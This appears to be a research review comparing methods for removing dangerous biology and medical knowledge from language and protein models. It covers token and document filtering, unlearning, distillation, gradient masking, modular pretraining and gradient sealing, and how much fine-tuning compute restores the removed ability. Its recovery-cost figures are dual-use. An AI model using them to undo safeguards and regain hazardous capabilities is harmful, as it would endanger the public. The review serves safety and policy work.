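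### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both stages of the *Deep Ignorance* filter keep or reject whole documents, but information about a subject often appears in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English text. It learned some French from phrases quoted in English articles.

Medical content is also scattered across documents. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical, so it missed a lot of medical content and removed a lot of other text.

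Their alternative is to remove individual tokens. If an article on hydroponic farming mentions salmonella, a token filter can remove the passage on food poisoning and leave the rest.

Labelling the tokens is the hard part. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal representation of a token into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

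Doing this for an entire training set would cost far too much, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier can use the words before and after a term to tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering the tokens that the classifier flags as medical. In loss masking, the model still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal does the same but also replaces the tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the model never sees them. This makes some sentences hard to follow, but it gives the model less chance to learn medicine from context.

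Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. At 521 million parameters, they set the filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and when asked how adults get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. These models scored slightly below the unfiltered model on biology and the same as it on other subjects.

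The effective-compute slowdown, which reached 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering, grew with model size. This follows from how loss falls as training compute C increases. Suppose that loss on medical text falls as

unfiltered loss = A × C^(−a)

filtered loss = B × C^(−b)

where b is smaller than a, because a filtered model learns less medicine from each increase in compute. Finding the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same loss as the filtered one gives

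slowdown = (B ÷ A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

The last exponent is positive, so the slowdown grows with compute. If b were half of a (an invented figure), a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. The slowdown grows even if the filter gets no better, because the unfiltered model's lead over the filtered one widens.

Filtering is also less effective when it starts late. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. A developer who discovers a problem late in a run can't fix it by cleaning up the remaining data.

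### How much longer recovery took

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

Their headline claim that filtering is ten times more robust than RMU, a leading unlearning method, is true only of token removal. Document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used, was only slightly more robust than RMU.

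This is hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments differ. Medicine is a much bigger subject than the biology in WMDP, and the document filter left a lot of medical text in the training data. The comparison methods also differed, and one team measured loss while the other used exam questions. Rathi and Radford also used the learning rate that restored each model fastest, which makes the test harder. We can't tell from these studies which difference mattered most, so a developer who filters whole documents shouldn't count on a tenfold advantage over unlearning.

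The RMU model also recovered more abruptly than the filtered models. It started out much worse at predicting medical text than any of them, with a loss three times that of the token-removal model, but regained most of the lost performance within a few steps. The filtered models improved gradually, as you would expect if they were learning the subject for the first time.

Larger models needed less fine-tuning compute, as a share of pretraining compute, to recover the capability. This was true of both filtering and RMU, but the share fell faster for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage grew with size. The absolute amount of compute needed for recovery may still rise, because pretraining compute rises steeply as models grow. In protein models, by contrast, Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size on their main test.

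Some researchers worry that a filtered model will be harder to control because it won't recognise a dangerous subject when someone asks about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused harmless ones. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore add refusal training to a token-filtered model, although people who have the weights can easily undo that training.

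### Genome models

Developers of biological models have already released models trained on filtered data. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants). Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues (2025) improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by training it further on the missing kind of data.

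That result shows that some of the lost ability can be restored. How much came back is unknown, because nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues did train unfiltered versions of their protein models, and found that fine-tuning the filtered models closed almost all of the gap between the two.

### What filters miss and what they throw away

O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing text that the model needed rather than letting relevant text through. In one of their tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. That proportion was probably higher in the real training data. When they set the classifier to reject only documents with a better than even chance of being relevant, the keyword list and classifier together removed 0.94% of web pages, about a ninth of what the keyword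 list removed alone. Most of the pages that the classifier spared may have been harmless.

The keyword list contains terms such as "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so the strong filter will have removed a good deal of ordinary medical science. This loss would hardly affect MMLU scores, because the benchmark's biology questions are mostly at school and college level, while the missing papers would matter most to someone developing a vaccine or studying an outbreak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. That is a fair summary of the benchmark results, but the researchers most affected would be those working on closely related tasks.

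Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random to test the effect of labelling errors. The first few errors did the most damage, and further errors made less difference. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing much more text, since a large enough model can learn the permitted subjects from what remains. But stricter filters also made Rathi and Radford's models somewhat worse at everything.

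The labels came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. A developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label the data, but token classifiers may not need one. In a small test, a token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels became more accurate than the weaker classifier, but a document classifier trained the same way did not.

Larger models may also need less text to learn from. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous ability from a few passages that the filter misses. Filtering has so far become more effective as models grow, but in that case the trend would reverse at some size. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and the *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion, so neither study can rule this out for today's leading open-weight models.

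### Abilities that do not depend on specialist facts

Filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team could be made to comply with harmful requests. One was trained on ordinary text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. Compared with versions of the unfiltered model, versions of the filtered one were only slightly harder to make compliant through fine-tuning, and much easier to make compliant through examples in a prompt.

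One proposed explanation is that facts about a pathogen are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove most of the places where a model could learn them. Being rude or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn either from almost any text. This hypothesis is based on a few small models, but it fits the results so far.

Many dangerous abilities probably depend on both specialist knowledge and general skill. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, takes some specialist knowledge and some general programming skill, and a developer who filtered out enough code to prevent it would have a much less useful model. Reasoning is a similar problem. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information in the prompt because they kept the general ability to read and apply a scientific text.

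Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas a developer wants to remove the text that makes a model better at medicine. The two overlap, but some influential passages may not mention medicine at all. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but says researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

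## Can developers buy more lasting removal by spending more compute?

Yes, but the method that uses the most compute isn't the most durable. Distilling an unlearned model into a new one can take 60–80% of the compute of retraining, and at best the removal is as durable as with data filtering. Suppressing a subject during pretraining adds only about 2% to the compute, yet in the only study that has tried it, undoing the suppression took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering. Most of this evidence comes from models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

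### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make a smaller, cheaper version of a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can also make unlearning harder to undo.

They began by testing why unlearning fails. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. The English-only model represented perfect removal because it had never seen the Korean text. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. But when they trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster, because fine-tuning had changed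 its outputs but left the knowledge in its weights.

A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only teacher. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The result was the same when the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. The developer first unlearns the capability in the original model with a method that takes little compute, then trains a new, randomly initialized model to match the unlearned model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text. The new model learns only from those predictions, so it doesn't acquire the suppressed knowledge that remains in the unlearned model's weights.

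Starting from random weights costs nearly as much as pretraining again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it through distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers

α sets the amount of damage, and β, which matters less, sets the size of the random numbers. The student is the unlearned model if α is 0 and a completely random model if α and β are both 1. More damage destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of everything else, so the repair takes longer. Lee and colleagues stopped the repair once the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance in the retain domain, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

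At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels, because only the unlearning step uses them.

UNDO saves compute only for a developer who has already trained the model. If the dangerous subject is a small part of the data, training a model and then applying UNDO takes as much compute as 1.6 to 1.8 pretraining runs, training it and then retraining on filtered data takes about two, and filtering before the first run takes little more than one. The saving on labels is also smaller than it sounds, since a classifier can label a whole training set with little compute, as the *Deep Ignorance* filter did. A more useful advantage is that the developer can test the unlearned model before starting the distillation, whereas the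 flaws in a filter may not show until the end of a full run.

Critics think UNDO uses far too much compute. They had hoped that 1% of pretraining compute might give nearly complete protection, but it takes roughly 30% to get even halfway from the durability of ordinary unlearning to that of filtering. Lee and colleagues accept that distillation takes much more compute than fine-tuning-based unlearning, but argue that it is justified when removal is critical. They add that many developers distil their models anyway, so unlearning first would require little extra compute. This is a good answer for a small model that a developer already planned to distil from a larger one, but not for the developer's largest model, which would be distilled only to remove the capability.

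UNDO did less well in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. The treated model relearned more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between durability and general ability. The researchers suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pretraining. They expect that a developer with more compute and the original data would do better, but nobody has shown this yet.

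The student's resistance to relearning also depends on how well unlearning worked in the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division after RMU, compared with 1.3% after a method that trains the model towards random guessing. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning than the student distilled from the other teacher.

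Knowledge might also leak through training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a model to count letters in phrases, then fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on the first model's answers to unrelated instructions. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, even though they had removed everything to do with counting or spelling. In another test, the copy partly learned an arbitrary numerical task that it previously couldn't do at all. This happened when they trained it on the first model's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, excluding digits and task-related words, but not when they used only the first model's text.

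UNDO also trains on output probabilities, and its student keeps part of the teacher's weights. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test unlearned models, and a teacher with a suppressed skill may not pass it on as readily as one that uses it. Still, earlier work found that a trait passed between copies of one base model but not between different base models, so starting the student from completely random weights is probably safer.

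### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A developer can leave dangerous text in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that can later be cut out. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how every weight should change to improve the predictions. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of blocking some of those changes depending on the text.

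In one experiment on children's stories, the amount of blocking depended on the word. "Tree" appeared only in the stories the model was supposed to forget, so it could change only the removable part. "Bird" was more common in those stories but also appeared in others, so it still had 59% of its usual effect on the rest of the network. "Flew" had 81% of its usual effect.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a more efficient version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word separately.

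When training on an article labelled as biology, the program uses the whole network to make predictions but updates only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. It trains the whole network as usual on the remaining articles, because some may contain unlabelled biology. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

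The resulting model performed as well on history, geography and culture as an ordinary model trained with 5–6% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it performed as well as one trained with 38% less. Filtering out only the biology articles reduced that figure to 7%, and filtering out all four subjects raised it to 67%.

That extra compute did not make the removal more durable than filtering did. Fine-tuning the masked model back to the ordinary model's level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text. The strictly filtered model also took 92 million, the one trained without biology articles took 85 million, and a model treated with RMU took 13 million. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so restoring the masked and strictly filtered models took about two-thirds as much. Those two models probably had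 very little hidden biology left to recover.

Masking tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it like any other. With masking, the reserved weights already handle biology, so an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights, and the developer removes what the model learned from it along with the rest of the biology knowledge.

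Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. After they cut out the part reserved for Spanish, the 144 million unlabelled tokens had taught the model only as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens would teach an ordinary model, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If the leak kept shrinking at much larger sizes, that would help with Rathi and Radford's worry that a capable model could learn a lot from the few passages a filter misses.

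The same run also produces a version with the capability, which the developer can keep private, but this version may know little biology. With full masking, its knowledge of biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, because only the small reserved part of the model had learned from the labelled articles. Looser masking improved that knowledge considerably while still allowing strong removal.

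Modular pretraining extends the idea to several subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each subject. Training on virology papers runs the core and the virology module together. It always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core only half the time. Training on general text updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core works with or without the modules. Deleting the virology module removes most of what the model learned about virology.

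Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. One run produced the core alone and the core with each of the four modules. These five versions performed about as well as five separately filtered models, which would have taken five times the compute to train. A developer who only wants a public model saves no compute this way, because a single filtered run would be enough.

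A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers trained a model on data without the four subjects, then trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject. Without its adapters, the model is a filtered model, so a developer could publish it and keep the adapters private. But performance generally dropped when several adapters were on at once, whereas modules could be combined freely.

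Modules also did clearly better than filtering when labels were incomplete. With half the data unlabelled, the filtered models were as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The modular model was as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, so it still had a lot of knowledge of those subjects.

The modular model resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models, but Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about 0.5 million tokens per subject. They expect that more text would restore some of the ability in both kinds of model. They don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

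Selective masking and modular pretraining can't help a developer who has already trained a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, REX, that is meant to move dangerous knowledge into removable parts of a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX finds the experts that are used more for dangerous text than for general text, adds a copy of each, and weakens the originals. It then trains the copies on dangerous text and the original experts on general text, so that the original experts lose the dangerous knowledge. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

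In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the added experts lowered accuracy on WMDP biology by 48 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. After another 250 million tokens of ordinary training, the biology score rose from 32% to 43% for the REX model and from 44% to 78% for a model treated with RMU.

This comparison covers only the developer's own training. In the process that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer puts the added experts back for this stage so that they can absorb any dangerous knowledge the training brings in, then removes them again before release. Someone who downloads the public model would fine-tune it without those experts, so we can't infer from the result how much training they would need.

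### Suppressing the subject throughout pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, starts with ordinary document filtering but also uses the text that the filter removes. After every 50 training steps on the filtered data, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them.

Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but during pretraining, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps help protect the model's other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six more elaborate ways of suppressing the subject in a small model, and gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between durability and general performance.

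Training uses running averages of past gradients to calculate each change to the weights. The smallest model's loss on biology text rose by 25.6 when learning and suppression shared these averages, but by only 0.57 when each had its own. Sharing also made the suppression look much stronger, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Storing a second set of averages takes 33–50% more memory, a larger burden than the 2% of extra compute.

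Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology to check whether removal harmed knowledge the model should keep. They fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data at predicting unseen PubMed text. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached that level fastest.

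The table gives their results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The last three columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions before any fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model. A higher number means the model is weaker in that subject, which is intended for medicine and a side effect for the others.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
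|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, and about 14 times as much as undoing filtering followed by RMU. The model that had both filtering and RMU started out the worst at medicine but recovered almost as quickly as the model that had only filtering.

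DETER harmed biology performance somewhat more than document filtering did, but less than the other two methods. The side effects were worse in the smallest model, where the loss on biology questions rose by 1.01. In a model with 521 million parameters, starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining raised DETER's advantage over filtering from 13.5 times to 16 times, but it also harmed biology performance more.

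Even so, the 20-fold difference is between two small amounts. The 2.09 million tokens were 0.010% of the number used in pretraining, and every model that Glarou and Jaggi tested eventually matched the unfiltered one. They pretrained only one model for each method and size, so they can't say how much of the difference was due to chance.

The size of DETER's advantage also depends on the test. The DETER model needed nine times as many fine-tuning tokens as the token-filtered model to reach the target on PubMed text. But after further fine-tuning, the two models were about equally weak on medical exam questions. DETER may therefore be little better than token filtering at stopping a persistent person from getting useful medical answers.

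The ratios also vary between studies. In the DETER experiment, token filtering took about twice as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it took about nine times as much, even though both teams used medicine and PubMed. The factor of 20 is therefore only a rough indication until someone repeats the DETER experiment. Combining suppression with token filtering might work better than either alone, but Glarou and Jaggi left that for later work.

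### Making a finished model slow to learn

Gradient sealing, a September 2026 technique, tries to make a finished model resist learning a subject later, whether or not it already knows it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* relies on the gates inside each layer, which control how strongly signals pass through. During training, the change to the weights behind a gate depends on the gate's slope, meaning how much its output changes when its input does:

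change to the weights ∝ slope of the gate × other signals

When a gate's input is strongly negative, the slope is close to zero, so training hardly changes those weights.

The developer first makes a throwaway copy of the model, trains it briefly on the forbidden subject, and notes which gates' inputs rise the most. The developer then trains the original model to push the inputs of those gates well below zero. The same training also suppresses answers on the forbidden subject and preserves performance on everything else.

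The researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuned it on biology documents that they hadn't used for the sealing. After 125 updates, it scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 65.4% for the untreated model. A model treated with RMU, which is easy to undo, scored 34.8% after the same fine-tuning, so this test was probably too weak to show how durable sealing is.

Sealing failed in a harder test, where it was meant to stop Qwen3.5-9B from learning facts about invented authors. After fine-tuning on different facts about the same authors than those used for sealing, the model scored 92.9% on a measure of how much of the answers could be extracted, slightly more than the 90.9% for an undefended model. Sealing the model against the exact facts used in fine-tuning lowered the score to 45.1%, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which data someone else will choose.

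One reason may be that a model can learn the same material through many channels. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the researchers blocked all updates through the 10% of channels in each layer that seemed most important for learning the new facts. The model still learned about three-quarters as much as it did without the block.

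## What do the two sides pay in the same units, and does the gap change with model size?

A developer who plans ahead can filter the training data for less than 1% extra compute, and undoing the filter has usually taken far less compute than that. Larger models take more compute to restore, but studies disagree on whether that amount rises or falls as a share of pretraining compute. No recovery run that researchers have priced used more than about $80 of chip time. Finding suitable data, and people who can use it, may cost much more.

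### The protein models

The most complete measurements come from an October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Developers usually publish the weights of biological models, and many are small enough to train at several sizes.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn by predicting hidden letters. The team trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, all on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the 49.5 million sequences. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1%.

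Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and barely changed their predictions for other proteins. The damage grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. The team also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then scored the rankings against laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

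These averages hide large differences between viruses. In one of the largest filtered models, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to predict sequences. For some other families, filtering hardly changed the mutation scores. Stricter filtering also had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the strictest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but did only 1.6 times as much damage.

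The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. The table shows what this took after the strictest filter. The dollar figures and token shares are for the sequence test.

| Parameters | Matching the twin on viral sequences (exaFLOPs) | Chip time | Share of pretraining tokens | Matching the twin on viral mutations (exaFLOPs) |
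|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | under 0.05% | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | 0.08–0.12% | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.29–0.33% | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% | 4.8–7.1 |

Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but the amount they had to regain grew faster with size, so they needed more tokens as well as more compute per token. The range for the largest model is wide because the team scored it on the sequence test at only four points during fine-tuning.

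The sequence figures are for phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses, which took longer to restore than viruses that infect humans. At 650 million parameters, restoring knowledge of pathogens on biosecurity control lists took 1.2–1.7 exaFLOPs, about a third as much compute. The headline price of about $80 may therefore overstate the cost of restoring the most worrying part of the missing knowledge.

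Fine-tuning a filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored some of its ability on viral mutations, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of tests, it closed 33%. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

The team trained each model only once, so some of the difference between sizes could be chance. They used a single model design, which predicts viral proteins less well than some others, and trained it for less than a third as many steps as its original developers did. The damage from filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have made recovery more expensive. But they tried only ordinary fine-tuning on the missing data, and they think cheaper methods may exist. Their tests are only proxies for harm, and their cost figures leave out data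 gathering.

### One conversion, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail about their 6.9-billion-parameter language models to put both sides' compute in the same units:

training = 8.32 × 6.86 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP

filtering ≈ 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.83% of training

fine-tuning = 8.32 × 6.86 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.055% of training

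On these figures, filtering took 15 times as much compute as the longest fine-tuning attempt to undo it. The multiplier of 8.32 includes the calculations that the team repeated to save memory. With the usual multiplier of 6, the fine-tuning would have taken about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, and filtering 21 times as much.

Running large language models to label and rewrite examples for the classifier took about two-thirds of the filtering compute. Scanning the training data with the finished classifier took about 0.25% of the training compute.

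The gap is much wider in chip time. At $4 an hour, the filtering run would cost about $11,500, although many of its chips were probably idle. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs took about 10 hours on an H200, a slightly newer chip, and cost about $50. Pricing that run from its FLOP count gives about $41. In dollars, filtering cost about 230 times as much as the fine-tuning run.

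Neither ratio gives the cost of undoing the filter, because the filtered models still hadn't caught up when the fine-tuning ended. The ratios also make filtering look like a worse bargain than it is. Training one model cost about $63,000 in chip time, which the developer had to spend with or without the filter, and the filter added less than a fifth to that. A developer who had already trained an unfiltered model would have to spend the $63,000 again to train a filtered one, which is more than 1,000 times the price of the fine-tuning run.

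### The methods side by side

The next table gives the compute used for removal as a share of pretraining compute, and the tokens used for recovery as a share of pretraining tokens. The two shares are comparable when fine-tuning updates all the weights. The last column shows what each team counted as recovery.

| Method and model | Removal cost | Recovery cost | What counts as recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
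| Document filtering, 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | 0.6–0.8% | more than 0.055% | Matching the unfiltered model on biology questions; not reached |
| Filtering viral proteins, 3 billion (Maiwald and colleagues) | not reported | 0.25–0.42% | Matching the unfiltered model on viral sequences |
| The same model | not reported | 0.08–0.12% | Matching it on viral mutations |
| Document filtering, 1.03 billion (Glarou and Jaggi) | not reported | 0.0005% | Matching the unfiltered model on medical papers |
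| Document filtering, then RMU, 1.03 billion (same team) | filtering, plus an RMU run on forget text equal to about 2% of pretraining tokens | 0.0007% | Same |
| Token filtering, 1.03 billion (same team) | not reported | 0.0011% | Same |
| DETER, 1.03 billion (same team) | filtering, plus about 2% | 0.010% | Same |
| RMU, 254 million (Shilov and colleagues) | not reported | 0.35% of the training set | Matching an ordinary model on biology text |
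| Strict filtering, 254 million (same team) | not reported | 2.5% of the training set | Same |
| Selective masking, 254 million (same team) | 5–6%, as lost general ability | 2.5% of the training set | Same |
| UNDO, small models (Lee and colleagues) | 60–80% of a retraining run | similar to perfect filtering | Relearning speed, with no token count |

The figures for filtering alone run from 0.0005% to 2.5%, a factor of about 5,000. Differences in filter quality probably explain at most a small part of this range. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the model only had to get slightly better at predicting medical papers, and it had probably picked up some medicine from documents that the filter missed. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on an encyclopedia with much of the biology removed, so it had most of the subject left to learn. The table therefore gives a fair comparison of methods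 within one study, but not across studies.

The differences between these shares are small in dollars. At $3.30 per exaFLOP, the compute for undoing DETER costs about four cents, compared with a fifth of a cent for document filtering. DETER's advantage would matter only if it held for models that cost far more to fine-tune, or if the extra text were hard to find.

### What changes as models grow

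As models grow, recovery takes a smaller share of pretraining compute in Rathi and Radford's language models but a larger share in the protein models trained by Maiwald and colleagues. Some of this difference comes from how each team set its pretraining budget.

Rathi and Radford increased the pretraining text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This lowers recovery tokens as a share of pretraining tokens, even if larger models need just as many tokens to recover. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount of text, so their shares vary only with the number of recovery tokens.

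Glarou and Jaggi also increased the pretraining text in proportion to model size, and they report the recovery tokens separately. Undoing document filtering took 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. The token count changed little, but as a share of pretraining text it fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%, because the larger model had nine times as much text. Undoing DETER took 0.39 million tokens at the smallest size and 2.09 million at the largest, so its share fell only from 0.017% to 0.010%. They used weaker suppression on the largest model, so the comparison across sizes isn't exact.

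The protein result might also have reversed if the amount of pretraining text had grown with model size. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, recovery tokens rose by a factor of two to five, while parameters rose by a factor of 20. If the pretraining text had also grown 20-fold, and recovery had still taken two to five times as many tokens, recovery tokens would have fallen as a share of pretraining tokens.

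Even so, the two kinds of model seem to differ. The number of tokens needed to restore the capability rose with size in the protein models but stayed roughly flat in the language models with document filtering. This is possibly because the protein filter removed nearly everything on its subject, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could widen quickly as the models grew, while the medical filter used on the language models let more through.

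The developer's costs change with size as well. A classifier does the same work on a document whatever the size of the model that will train on it, while training a larger model takes more compute for each token. As a share of training compute, filtering should therefore get cheaper as models grow, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may. The two sides' costs compare as

filtering compute ÷ recovery compute = (f × D) ÷ (6 × N × R)

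where f is the compute needed to filter one token, D the number of pretraining tokens, N the number of parameters and R the number of recovery tokens. If D grows in step with N and R stays the same, as it roughly did in Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, this ratio is the same at every size. If D stays the same and R grows, as in the protein models, the ratio falls and filtering becomes a better bargain for the developer.

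For a developer who has to repeat the whole pretraining run, the simpler ratio D ÷ R applies. It rises with model size in the language models, so late removal becomes steadily less worthwhile. In the protein models, it fell over most of the size range.

### What would settle the trend

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sets out a way to state such questions precisely. The framework deals with the effort that developers need to keep larger models safe, but the same mathematics can describe the effort needed to undo a safeguard. Suppose that

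recovery compute = a × N^r

pretraining compute = b × N^p

where a and b are constants. The recovery share then changes with model size as N^(r − p). It rises if r is larger than p and falls if r is smaller, so an exponent for recovery means little until we know how the pretraining budget grows. If every model trains on the same amount of text, p is 1. If the text grows in step with the parameters, p is 2. For the absolute cost the threshold is 0, since any positive r makes larger models more expensive to restore.

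For the protein models, the intervals for r in the first table are 1.5 to 1.9 from 150 million to 650 million parameters, and 0.7 to 1.2 from 650 million to 3 billion. Since p is 1, the share clearly rose over the first step but could have risen or fallen over the second. For Glarou and Jaggi's models, r is about 0.9 for document filtering and 1.8 for DETER, both below their p of 2. All these exponents are well above 0, so the absolute cost of recovery rose with model size in both studies.

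These estimates are too rough to extrapolate to much larger models. Extending the protein results to 300 billion parameters with an exponent of 0.7 would give a recovery cost of about $1,200, which a hobbyist could afford, but an exponent of 1.9 would give about $500,000.

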